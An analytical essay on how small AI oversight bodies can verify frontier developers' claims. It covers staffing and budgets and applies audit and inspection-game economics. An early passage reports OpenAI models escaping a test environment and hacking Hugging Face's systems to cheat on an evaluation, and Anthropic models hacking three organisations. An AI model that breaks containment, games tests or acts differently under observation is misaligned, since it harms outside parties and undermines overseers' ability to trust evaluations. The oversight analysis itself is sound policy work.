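# Can an AI oversight body with few staff verify developers' claims under information asymmetry?

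## Who checks AI developers' claims, and with how many people

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a good deal of information about their own products, and the public bodies that oversee them have to decide how much of it to believe. Developers usually publish this information in a system card, or model card, released with a new model. Suppose a developer reports in its system card that a model scored 80 per cent on a set of hacking tasks and refused every request for help with a biological weapon. Both statements may well be true, but an official reading the card does not know whether the model was trained on those tasks or similar ones, how many attempts the developer allowed at each task, how hard the testers tried to get round a refusal, or whether the version tested is the version on sale.

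The developer knows all this, and rereading the card will not help the oversight body, because everything in it comes from the developer. Reading the developer's own documents, however closely, is only review, while verification means establishing that a claim is true from evidence the developer does not control.

### Four kinds of claim

How hard a claim is to verify depends largely on whether it concerns a model's performance, its safeguards, the company's procedures, or the company's internal use of its models and any resulting incidents.

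A performance claim states what a model can do, usually as a score. Outsiders can verify it by running the model themselves on held-out items (tasks the developer has never seen) with a known harness (the software that sets the model's tools, memory, number of attempts and budget during a test). They need only send inputs and read outputs. A score that nobody has repeated in this way can mislead even the developer, as an evaluation at OpenAI showed in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in third-party software and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to this early account, they did so to cheat on the evaluation. Any score from such a run would have been a poor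 measure of the skill being tested.

Safeguards claims concern what a model will refuse to do or what the company's filters will stop. Outsiders test these claims by attacking the safeguards. A single successful attack refutes the claim, while a hundred failures only make it more likely to be true. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Verifying that the developers then fixed these vulnerabilities requires new attacks.

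Testing a model cannot settle claims about a company's procedures, such as that it ran certain tests before release or followed its published safety framework. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. So far, then, no public body has undertaken to check a company's claim that it is keeping the pact. To verify such a claim, an official would want dated records that the company cannot rewrite and separate interviews with the staff who did the work. AP reported that the European Commission reserves the right to hold such interviews during investigations.

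The last kind of claim covers internal use and incidents. At the end of July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, in the words of the same AP report. Some of the evidence here is outside the developer's control, because the affected organisations have their own logs. They can confirm the break-ins they know about, but not that the company's list is complete.

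### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Information asymmetry means that the developer knows things about its models and conduct that the overseer does not know and cannot easily observe. These are either hidden facts, meaning what the model can do, or hidden conduct, meaning what the company did. Claims about performance and safeguards mostly depend on hidden facts, while claims about procedures and incidents mostly depend on hidden conduct.

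The distinction matters in practice because an official who gets access next month can still test a model for a hidden fact, provided the company has not changed the model in the meantime. Past conduct can no longer be observed, and the remaining evidence of it is mostly records the company keeps. The developer may not know the hidden facts either. A company that has never tried a certain attack on its model cannot honestly say whether the attack works, and an overseer who compels it to open its files will not find the answer there.

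Models that a company uses only internally combine the two problems. When a model is on public sale, the overseer gets a lot of outside help because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about its failures and competitors run comparisons. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU, Californian and New York rules and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They argue that internal use produces none of these signals, so regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. Officials cannot buy access to a model that is not for sale, so checking even a performance claim, otherwise the easiest kind to verify, depends on the developer's cooperation.

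Testing the public version of a model is a poor substitute for testing the versions used inside the company. Companies often work internally with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper describe how companies may also give these versions powers no customer would get, including write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems. The same underlying model can therefore carry different risks inside the company and outside it. Claims about this kind of use reach the public only when an executive chooses to make them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generates about 90 per cent of the company's internal code, but only Anthropic can say what counts as internal code and who did the counting.

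Kwon and Casper also detail a circularity in the law. Normally a regulator first establishes that a company falls under the rules and then compels it to disclose information. For a purely internal model, the regulator cannot yet demand the facts that would bring the company under the rules (how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, and whether it is in use). New York partly gets around this by making large developers register, so its office at least knows whom to ask. But the office does not learn from registration what systems those developers run, and its power to obtain documents on request is of limited use if it does not know what to request.

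An assessment can also become outdated as a developer changes its system. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and adds tools through February. By March the system may be substantially different, yet each change was too small to report under the company's own criteria. The California and New York laws both attach duties to "extensive" internal use without defining the word, and each quarter they require a summary of the company's risk assessment without the data behind it. By contrast, US nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before and during testing.

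The claim that internal use gives off no signals is a little too strong after the summer of 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins both began in tests inside the company, and both left traces on other people's machines. Officials have also opened channels for insiders. The Commission has launched a whistleblower tool, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that New York's attorney general advertised a portal for tech workers in September. But these signals arrive when something has gone badly wrong or when somebody takes a personal risk. Kwon and Casper are still right on the narrower point that regulators see nothing of normal operation and so have no baseline against which to notice a worrying change.

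### What enforcement capacity consists of

Whether an oversight body can address these gaps depends on its enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, computing power, money and legal powers it can use to detect breaches and act on them. A body can have some of these without the others.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no direct regulatory powers. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

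Expertise is harder to get than staff posts. Most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary reply in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Yet the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. Its present head has a doctorate in neuroscience and a career in telecoms policy, but no direct experience of AI safety. Recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales compete badly with AI companies' offers, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from August. They also compete badly with other governments. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found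 from public LinkedIn profiles that at least two members of the AI Office left for the UK institute in 2025.

The United States has the same difficulty. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that the people who can test models would easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI still has a strong technical reputation, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. But it has struggled to keep its leaders. The White House removed a new director in April 2026 after four days, his successor resigned within months, and in October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials were about to leave for the White House. Because the office is small, it may lose a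 fair part of its knowledge with them.

Computing power gets less attention than it should. Testing a model that works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, requires many long runs, and each one costs money. An oversight body that cannot pay for them ends up relying on the developer's runs, so it is again reviewing the developer's evidence instead of testing the model itself.

Money also buys some of what an oversight body needs to check claims, and the UK is well ahead on funding. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, based on a £240 million grant in 2025. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British budget of October 2026 gave it more. The budget also set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional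 Security's *Budget comments*. That unit would deal with claims about incidents, which model testing hardly covers.

### The main bodies

US states are only now setting up their offices. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and routes developers' reports through two existing offices. New York has created a new one, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), to carry out its RAISE Act from January 2027. Its first full-time employee is a deputy director, Marc Gilman, a lawyer who ran compliance at a security company. Staff of the state's Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and more hires will follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. In September, Finance.ua's Ukrainian report *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* noted that the state had set aside money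 for IT systems and a team but had not announced the office's size. In November the attorney general added her own enforcement unit, ASSET, which was still looking for attorneys when Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) appeared.

| Body | Role | Staff | Budget | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Supervises providers of general-purpose models across the EU | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the AI safety unit | €46.5m (2025 figure) | Pisonero Hernández; Transformer |
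| UK AI Security Institute | Tests the most powerful models before release | More than three times CAISI's | About £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | Transformer; Mint; AFP |
| US CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026) | Tests models that developers submit voluntarily | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10m a year | Transformer; FedScoop |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Handle the reports developers file under SB 53 | Not known | Not known | – |
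| New York: DIGIT | Registers large developers and receives their incident reports and risk assessments | One full-time hire by 21 September 2026, besides staff of the parent department | $10.4m for the RAISE Act | Spangler; WRFA; Finance.ua |
| New York: Attorney General's ASSET unit | Enforces the state's AI laws | Hiring in November 2026 | Not known | Legal 500 |

AISI's budget is several times CAISI's, but the figures in the table are only roughly comparable. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. At the exchange rate in Transformer's article on the AI Office, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, or nearly nine times CAISI's budget. The three estimates probably cover different years or different items of spending. AFP reported the new £120 million as a total rather than a yearly sum, so it should not simply be added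 to the £66 million.

CAISI's annual budget has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. A bill in Congress would double it, but FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing the real need would be closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrawn it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

### Reconciling the EU figures

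Press reports give staff numbers for the EU's AI Office that range from 35 to 145. They also give two other numbers, 38 and 160, that look as if they belong to the same series. Most of the disagreement arises because the numbers measure different things.

The largest current figure covers the whole EU AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament in the first half of 2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, and a Commission official told Dagens PS in August that it had about 145. Many of them do not supervise frontier developers. The office also coordinates technical standards, drafts guidance and codes of practice, does research, and represents the Commission in international forums, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

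The figures between 35 and 40 all refer to the staff of A3, the unit that deals with the most advanced models and one of six in the office. tportal, following Politico, counted 37 officials there at the end of July, and Stan counted 36 in the same week. The figure of 35 in Dagens PS is an estimate by an AI researcher, Théophile Touzet. Virkkunen's figure of "over 40" for the AI safety unit, evidently the same unit, is some months older. The difference is too small to matter for a sense of scale, and may arise because she included contract staff whom the journalists left out or because a few people left in the meantime.

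The figure of 38 is harder to interpret. AP reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. Taken literally, this would double the supervisory staff and bring the office to about 180. But Dagens PS still reported 145 staff, 35 of them supervisors, after the new powers took effect on 2 August, and on 8 September AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech notice, still put the enforcement team at 36. AP's 38 people are most likely unit A3 itself, which the Commission was presenting that day as its new enforcement team, but they could also be recruits who had not yet started. Either way, it would be wrong to add 38 to 36 and conclude that the EU had 74 supervisors at work.

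Pour Demain, a think tank, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports. In an open letter described by AI Founders, eight think tanks ask for the same number by the same year, up from 36, which would be more than a fourfold increase. Earlier, in 2025, Transformer wrote that even an office of 160 might be too small, but it was counting total staff. The office now has nearly 160 total staff, but less than a quarter of the 160 supervisors Pour Demain recommends.

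How thinly the staff are spread depends on how many developers they supervise. At the end of August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office supervises at least that many providers, since companies that had already published summaries were not on the list. Unit A3 supervises fewer, because it deals only with the strongest models. Christoph and tportal together name eight companies that the AI Office is watching: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They may not all have a model in the strictest category. If they did, 36 people would come to four or five per company, including managers and lawyers, and 160 people would come to 20.

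The American state laws cover fewer developers. New York's full duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, and California uses the same thresholds, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains. Few companies meet both. New York also plans to get help from outside DIGIT, from a new centre at Binghamton University funded with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The help with frameworks is review in the sense given above, but the evaluations could amount to verification if developers let the centre test the models that matter, including those they do not sell.

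## What economic theory predicts for an inspector with a small budget

Even with outside help of the kind New York is arranging, an oversight body will have time to examine only a few claims closely each year. Tax offices, environmental agencies and arms inspectors have long worked under the same limit, and economists have modelled what such inspectors can achieve. Most of the models assume that a firm breaks a rule whenever it benefits from doing so. Real developers may be more honest than that, but verification is needed only because the oversight body can't count on their honesty.

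### The price of a false claim

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that offenders compare what they stand to gain with their expected loss, which is the chance of detection times the penalty. An offence is not worth committing if the expected loss exceeds the gain. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker traced his interest in crime to a day when he was late to examine a student and parked illegally after weighing the price of a car park against the likely cost of a ticket.

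In an invented example, an AI oversight body supervises eight developers and can afford two deep audits a year. It picks the two developers at random, and an audit of a developer that has made a false claim uncovers it half the time. A developer that lies therefore has a one in four chance of being audited and a one in eight chance of being caught. If its turnover is €30 billion, a cap of 3 per cent, as in the EU, limits the fine to €900 million. The expected fine is then at most one eighth of that, or €112.5 million, so the developer gains on average from any false claim worth more than this to it.

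€112.5 million is less than a day and a half of turnover for a company of that size. If a false claim about safeguards let it launch a major model a month early, the gain could well be larger. The table shows what would raise the €112.5 million figure.

| Change to the invented example | Chance of detection | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 8 | €112.5m |
| Four audits a year instead of two | 1 in 4 | €225m |
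| A cheap screen narrows the suspects to four and never loses the offender | 1 in 4 | €225m |
| The same screen, but it loses the offender one time in four | 3 in 16 | about €169m |
| Two audits a year that always uncover a falsehood | 1 in 4 | €225m |
| An audit of every developer every year | 1 in 2 | €450m |

A good screen is as useful as doubling the audit staff, and it may cost far less. Results on a shared benchmark could serve as one. But a screen is useful only if it keeps the offender among the suspects. One that loses the offender half the time is useless, because choosing four developers at random would work as well. The last row shows that if audits miss half of all falsehoods, even an office with unlimited staff cannot deter a gain of €500 million by auditing each developer once a year.

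*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for an auditor who inspects m of a company's n controls and detects a deficiency in an inspected control with probability d. The chance of catching a particular deficient control over c yearly audits is 1 − (1 − dm/n)^c. With 20 controls, 8 inspections and a detection probability of 0.8, that chance is 0.32 in one year and 0.686 over three. The book concludes that regulators should improve detection and targeting instead of adding auditors. Doubling m has the same effect in the formula as doubling d, so whether this advice is right depends on what each costs. It holds if automated checks are cheap and skilled auditors are scarce, as they are in AI.

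Repeated audits help less with AI models than with a company's standing controls, because the developer may have altered or withdrawn a model before a later audit. In the invented example, three years of audits would raise the chance of detecting the false claim from 12.5 to 33 per cent, but only if it could still be detected in the third year.

The other factor in Becker's product is the penalty. To an offender who is indifferent to risk, a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine is as bad as a certain fine of $100, but the state spends much less on catching people when it relies on the larger fine. In theory, a tiny office could deter almost anything with ruinous fines and very few audits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which models an organisation auditing people who game its scoring rules, reaches the same result. Without a ceiling on penalties, an auditor that loses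 nothing from false accusations would cut the audit rate towards zero and raise the penalty without limit. The EU's cap on fines rules this out, so any deterrence beyond what the maximum fine provides has to come from a higher chance of detection.

A developer may also lose customers, investors or staff when an audit exposes it, so *Data Governance* adds this loss to the fine in its condition for compliance. For the UK institute and CAISI, which cannot fine anybody, this loss is the only deterrent. Evidence from environmental law is discouraging for them. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution and found that one more fine cut a state's violation rate by two thirds on average in the following year, counting its effect on the regulator's reputation among other firms. One more inspection did little by comparison, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Bad publicity about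 a frontier model may hurt a developer more than a warning letter hurts a polluter, but it would be unsafe to assume so.

### Why audits should be hard to predict

Becker's calculation takes the chance of an audit as given, but a developer and an inspector each adapt to what the other does. Game theorists model this contest as an inspection game, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these models. In a classic version by Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. The other side can count the inspections as they happen and breaks the rules at most once. If the inspector followed a fixed timetable, the other side would choose a period without an inspection, so the inspector's best strategy is to decide at random in each period whether to inspect.

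An office that can run two audits a year and has used both by June has no deterrent left until January, so a developer planning a doubtful claim will wait until July. The office would do better to hold one audit back.

In these games, a higher fine does not reduce the share of developers who lie. It only lets the office audit less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit costs the office €1 million, that exposing a falsehood is worth €10 million to it, and that audits still uncover half of all falsehoods. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than one developer in five is lying. If fewer lie, the office cuts back on audits to spend the money elsewhere, which makes lying profitable again. The share of liars therefore settles at one in five, regardless of the size of the fine.

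*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this pattern in a game between a problem-solver and its auditor, and calls it the "paradox of penalties". It cites laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to the penalty more than the theory predicts. So heavier fines probably deter some offenses, though fewer than Becker's formula predicts.

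An inspector with a small budget can deter violations by committing to a random inspection schedule in advance. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that if the inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used without committing, the inspected party obeys the law as long as inspections remain. An AI office could publish a rule that it will audit two developers a year, chosen by lot, whether or not it suspects anybody. Keeping to the rule may be hard because the audits find nothing when deterrence works, and whoever controls the budget may see them as waste.

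The office should keep the date and target of each audit secret but announce the audit rate. *Strategic Classification* assumes that firms that cannot observe the rate act on a belief about it that is no higher than the true rate. Under that assumption, keeping the rate secret can only weaken deterrence. Firms could in principle overestimate a secret rate, but newspapers publish the AI Office's staff numbers, which probably makes this less likely.

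Developers also learn about an inspector from how long it goes without auditing them. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector is functioning normally or is weak, meaning it lacks the capacity to do the job. A weak inspector still audits occasionally, but less often than a functioning one, even one making little effort. Each period without an audit therefore makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is weak. After long enough without an audit, the firm breaks the rules, even if the inspector is functioning normally and trying as hard as it can.

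Suppose an AI developer thinks the office's chance of auditing it each year is equally likely to be 25 per cent or 5 per cent. It then puts the chance of an audit in the first year at 15 per cent. After four years without one, it should put the probability that the lower rate is the true one at 72 per cent, and the chance of an audit the next year at under 11 per cent. With the detection rate and fine used above, the largest gain from cheating that the office can deter falls from €67.5 million to about €48 million, even though its actual audit rate has not changed.

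Lukyanov's paper is not about AI and should not be taken as a forecast. The silence it requires can be extremely long if the firm is patient, and detection in the model ends the firm's business with the inspector, whereas a real developer would pay a fine and carry on. Still, the paper offers a practical lesson that costs little to follow. An office gains by telling developers about its clean audits as well as those that find violations, because a completed audit shows that the inspector can do the work even if it finds nothing. Lukyanov also finds that, among inspectors with the same average audit rate at full effort, the one with the higher guaranteed minimum and the lower peak keeps firms' expectations up for longer during a silence. That favours a small, steady programme over an ambitious one that lapses whenever a director resigns.

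Few formal models deal with AI audits specifically, and those that do make assumptions that favor the inspector. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor and a company that has to remove certain data from a trained model. The auditor chooses how intensively to audit, while the company weighs the model's usefulness against the fine and the damage from corrective work. The paper assumes away much of the information asymmetry, because the auditor already knows the model's relevant characteristics and the proportion of data concerned, which registries and legal powers are supposed to supply. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies but leaves open what happens with a finite number of agents or with noisy verification, and an office with eight developers and unreliable tests faces both conditions.

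The most useful of these models for a small office concerns where to look. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor that measures several kinds of harm from statistics with noise added to protect privacy, and must commit in advance to how closely it will follow up each one. The developer sees this plan and directs its safety effort accordingly, so the remaining harm is concentrated where the auditor sees least. A published list of tests would similarly lead a frontier developer to fix what is on the list and neglect the rest. The office should therefore commit to auditing every area with some probability, including those it finds expensive to test.

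### Which reports deserve an audit

An inspector can also decide whether to audit based on what the developer reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor and a firm whose returns only the firm can see unless someone pays for an audit. If each possible report must either always or never trigger an audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm owes a fixed sum and is audited only if it reports that it earned too little to pay that sum. The audit then establishes what the firm earned, and it pays less. Checking low reports is enough because a firm gains nothing by overstating its returns.

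An inspector should check the reports that reduce a developer's obligations. A developer that classifies its model as dangerous takes on extra duties, so the inspector can usually accept that classification. It should save its audits for reports that a model falls below a danger threshold or that the safeguards hold. For ordinary performance, high scores are the ones to suspect, because they attract customers.

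Businesses default only occasionally, but nearly every developer will report that its safeguards are adequate, so auditing every favourable report would exhaust the budget at once. Townsend's answer was to audit at random. He considered a firm with two possible returns and started from a contract that requires an audit of every low report. Because a firm caught lying loses everything, the audit probability can fall somewhat below one without making lying worthwhile, and both parties can share the money saved.

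Townsend assumed that audits are always accurate, which no evaluator of AI models can guarantee. A developer can object that the test harness was poor or that the testers misread a refusal. Duncan and Nolan (2017), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, add disputes over reports to this kind of model and find that the best contracts then limit penalties and avoid random monitoring, even when the lender could commit to it. An AI office that relies on rare audits and heavy fines therefore needs findings that hold up when a developer disputes them, so each audit will take longer.

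An inspector can also save effort by first buying a cheap but imperfect signal, as in Menichini and Simmons' version of the model. The best policy is then to always audit for some combinations of signal and report and never for the others. For example, the office should audit if a developer claims strong safeguards and an outside test suggests weak ones. The test serves as the screen described in the earlier example and removes some of the need for random audits.

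In Townsend's model, the firm pays for the audit. An AI office that could charge developers for audits would be much less constrained by its budget, but who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

### Watching past offenders

Environmental economists long wondered why American firms usually obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. Winston Harrington's 1988 explanation was that a regulator can get more out of its inspections by sorting firms by their compliance record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) set out and tested his model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

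Firms start in a group with few inspections and low fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a second group with more inspections and higher fines, and it can return only if an inspection finds it compliant. Because returning is valuable, a firm in the second group may comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine. Economists call this effect leverage. Firms with low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. Firms with costs in between comply only while they are in the second group.

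Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms. In one treatment, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars, while the expected fine in the closely watched group was 150 (a one in two chance of losing 300). A player in that group who was inspected and found compliant had a 90 per cent chance of leaving it. Harrington's model predicts full compliance under these conditions, but players complied 63 per cent of the time. When the chance of leaving fell to 10 per cent, the model predicts no compliance, but players still complied 51 per cent of the time. Leverage therefore had a real effect, but a weaker one than the theory predicts. The students also responded gradually to incentives instead of switching at a threshold, which suggests that compliance would change gradually around a figure such as €112.5 million.

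Players in the lightly watched group behaved much worse. In the same treatment, they broke the rules 89 per cent of the time, about as predicted. Under the model's assumptions, about 69 per cent of such firms would be in that group at any moment. Harrington's scheme mainly produces good behaviour among the firms under close watch.

With eight developers, watching one closely also leaves fewer audits for the rest. Suppose the office reserves one of its two yearly audits for a developer it has already caught. That developer now faces a one in two chance of detection, enough to deter gains of up to €450 million. The other seven share one audit, so the gain it can deter for each of them drops from €112.5 million to about €64 million, plus whatever the threat of close watching adds. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a more economical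 scheme, which moves firms into the watched group at random and lets them out only when an inspection finds them compliant. Under this scheme, the office also doesn't have to wait for a first offence, which in frontier AI might be serious.

Both schemes need reliable findings. Cason and Gangadharan note that a harsher variant, which moves habitual offenders permanently into a third group, fails if inspectors sometimes find innocent firms guilty. Every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the office has to inspect all of them every time.

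*Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation of Harrington's puzzle, in which the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI office that deals with the same few companies on many duties could easily strike such bargains, and outsiders would struggle to tell them from weak enforcement.

### When silence is bad news

An inspector would need fewer audits if developers volunteered the truth. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers might do so without a legal duty. For example, eight developers might have safeguards that stop 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 20 per cent of attacks. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer stops the average, 55 per cent. The best developer therefore publishes its 90, and the average among the silent falls to 50. The developer with 80 then has reason to publish,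 followed by the one with 70. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only the worst developer is silent, and customers can infer that it is the worst.

Unravelling requires several conditions:

- Outsiders can verify what a company discloses, so that it may keep quiet but cannot lie.
- Disclosure costs little.
- Outsiders know that the company has the information.
- They agree on which results are good, and they draw the sceptical conclusion from silence.
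- The company suffers when they think badly of it.

Verification matters most, because if a developer that scored 20 can claim 90, no one can trust a published 90. A developer that really scored 90 then gains nothing by publishing it. A small office can do a lot here because it only has to make sure that published claims are true. It can leave customers and investors to judge the companies that publish nothing.

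*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. The other developers evidently did not expect silence to hurt them enough to make them publish. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unravelling, in which firms disclose because buyers treat silence as a bad sign, is often incomplete in practice. It adds that AI suppliers can publicise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. Similarly, when nutrition labels were voluntary, food companies with good products tended to disclose and those with bad ones often did not, until mandatory labels exposed the difference.

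A developer's silence can also be hard to interpret. It may have no results because it never ran the test. A careful company may also have a good reason to stay silent, since publishing details of an attack may help attackers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when outsiders are unsure how much disclosure costs a firm, firms may even disclose bad news systematically, so silence does not reliably identify the firms with the worst news. Customers, meanwhile, may not care about a risk that would fall mainly on other people.

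The law can create some of the missing conditions. If it requires developers to run a test, everybody knows that results exist. An oversight body can also apply the sceptical reading itself by treating any safeguard without published evidence as absent when it decides whom to audit.

### Judging developers against each other

A regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees can also get information by comparing them. In 1985 Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition for local monopolies such as utilities. The regulator does not know how cheaply a company could operate, but it can see the costs of similar companies. If it sets each company's price by the average cost of the others, a company cannot raise its own price by running up costs, and it keeps whatever it saves. Conditions that affect all the companies equally cancel out of the comparison.

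An AI office could compare developers' safety reports in a similar way. If seven developers report that a new attack defeats their safeguards and the eighth reports no trouble, the office has good reason to ask the eighth why. This comparison takes a few hours of reading and doesn't require access to any developer's model.

But Shleifer's regulator observes actual costs, while the AI office has only developers' claims. If seven developers report stopping 95 per cent of attacks and one reports 60, the one reporting 60 may be the only honest company, or the only one that tested properly. The office can't tell which claims are false just by comparing them, so it has to measure all the developers in the same way before it can learn much from the comparison.

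The market is also far from Shleifer's ideal of many similar firms. Developers sell to different customers, release weights or keep them secret, and use their models internally to different degrees. A regulator could adjust statistically for these differences with dozens of firms, but eight provide too little data. Shared errors are a worse problem, because no developer will stand out if all eight rely on the same flawed test.

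Companies can collude without a secret agreement. Eight companies that meet to discuss common testing practice can settle on a lenient method without anyone saying anything false. They can also drift toward one because no company wants to be the first to adopt a stricter test that makes its own model look worse. *Data Governance* treats this kind of problem as a coordination game with a good and a bad outcome, in which a legal minimum standard removes the bad one. Comparing developers should help an AI office decide which one to question first, but the comparison is too weak as evidence to justify a penalty.

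### What an inspector has to be able to see

All these schemes assume that an inspector who visits can find out what happened. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that this is true of frontier AI. They discuss approval regulation, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under which a firm must test a product before release and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. They argue that this works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, knows roughly what can go wrong, and can observe both that a drug is under development and that the firm has tested it. In the mathematical models of approval regulation, the regulator sees every experiment.

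Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Unlike a drug molecule, a model keeps changing as its developer modifies it, so it is unclear when a new product begins. Liver damage from drugs is familiar and its frequency is known, but testers who attack a model look mainly for harms they have already imagined. The paper compares this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better during testing than in use. Developers keep incomplete records, share them reluctantly, and may not document some internal tests at all.

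In Becker's calculation, this objection concerns the chance of detection. If nobody outside the company knows that it ran a test, an audit has almost no chance of uncovering a suppressed result, and no fine makes up for that. Even for drugs, observation is patchy once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research. Banks are easier to observe, but American agencies employed over 60,000 examiners to do it in 2022.

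Carpenter and Ezell deny that theirs is an impossibility result, and they supply much of the reply themselves. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting out data centres, or a regulator with access to their records, could notice it. The expense also keeps the number of developers small. Above all, institutions helped make drug trials observable through registration, professional standards and outside scientists who help design the studies. An AI office could similarly require developers to register important tests before running them, and it could give no credit for results from unregistered tests. Evaluators working inside a company, the arrangement that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines, could then check whether the register was complete.

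This reply is convincing about detecting large models but less convincing about tracking what happens to them afterwards. Computing records can reveal a big training run, but a safety test or a small modification uses far less computing power and would be easy to miss. Better algorithms may also let companies that nobody monitors build powerful models. Registration would help with tests that a developer intends to cite, but not with informal experiments whose results it would rather not disclose.

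Building such institutions also takes time. American drug regulators got the power to inspect and remove products in 1906, began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and could not demand proof of effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell accept that AI regulators might not have that long, because the most severe harms could be hard to recover from.

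## Experiments on how much access, data and computing power an AI auditor needs

In the invented example of eight developers, an audit misses half of all false claims. The share a real audit misses depends partly on what the auditor can see of the model, how many questions it can ask the model, and how much computing power it has to analyse the answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together and measured how well the audit worked.

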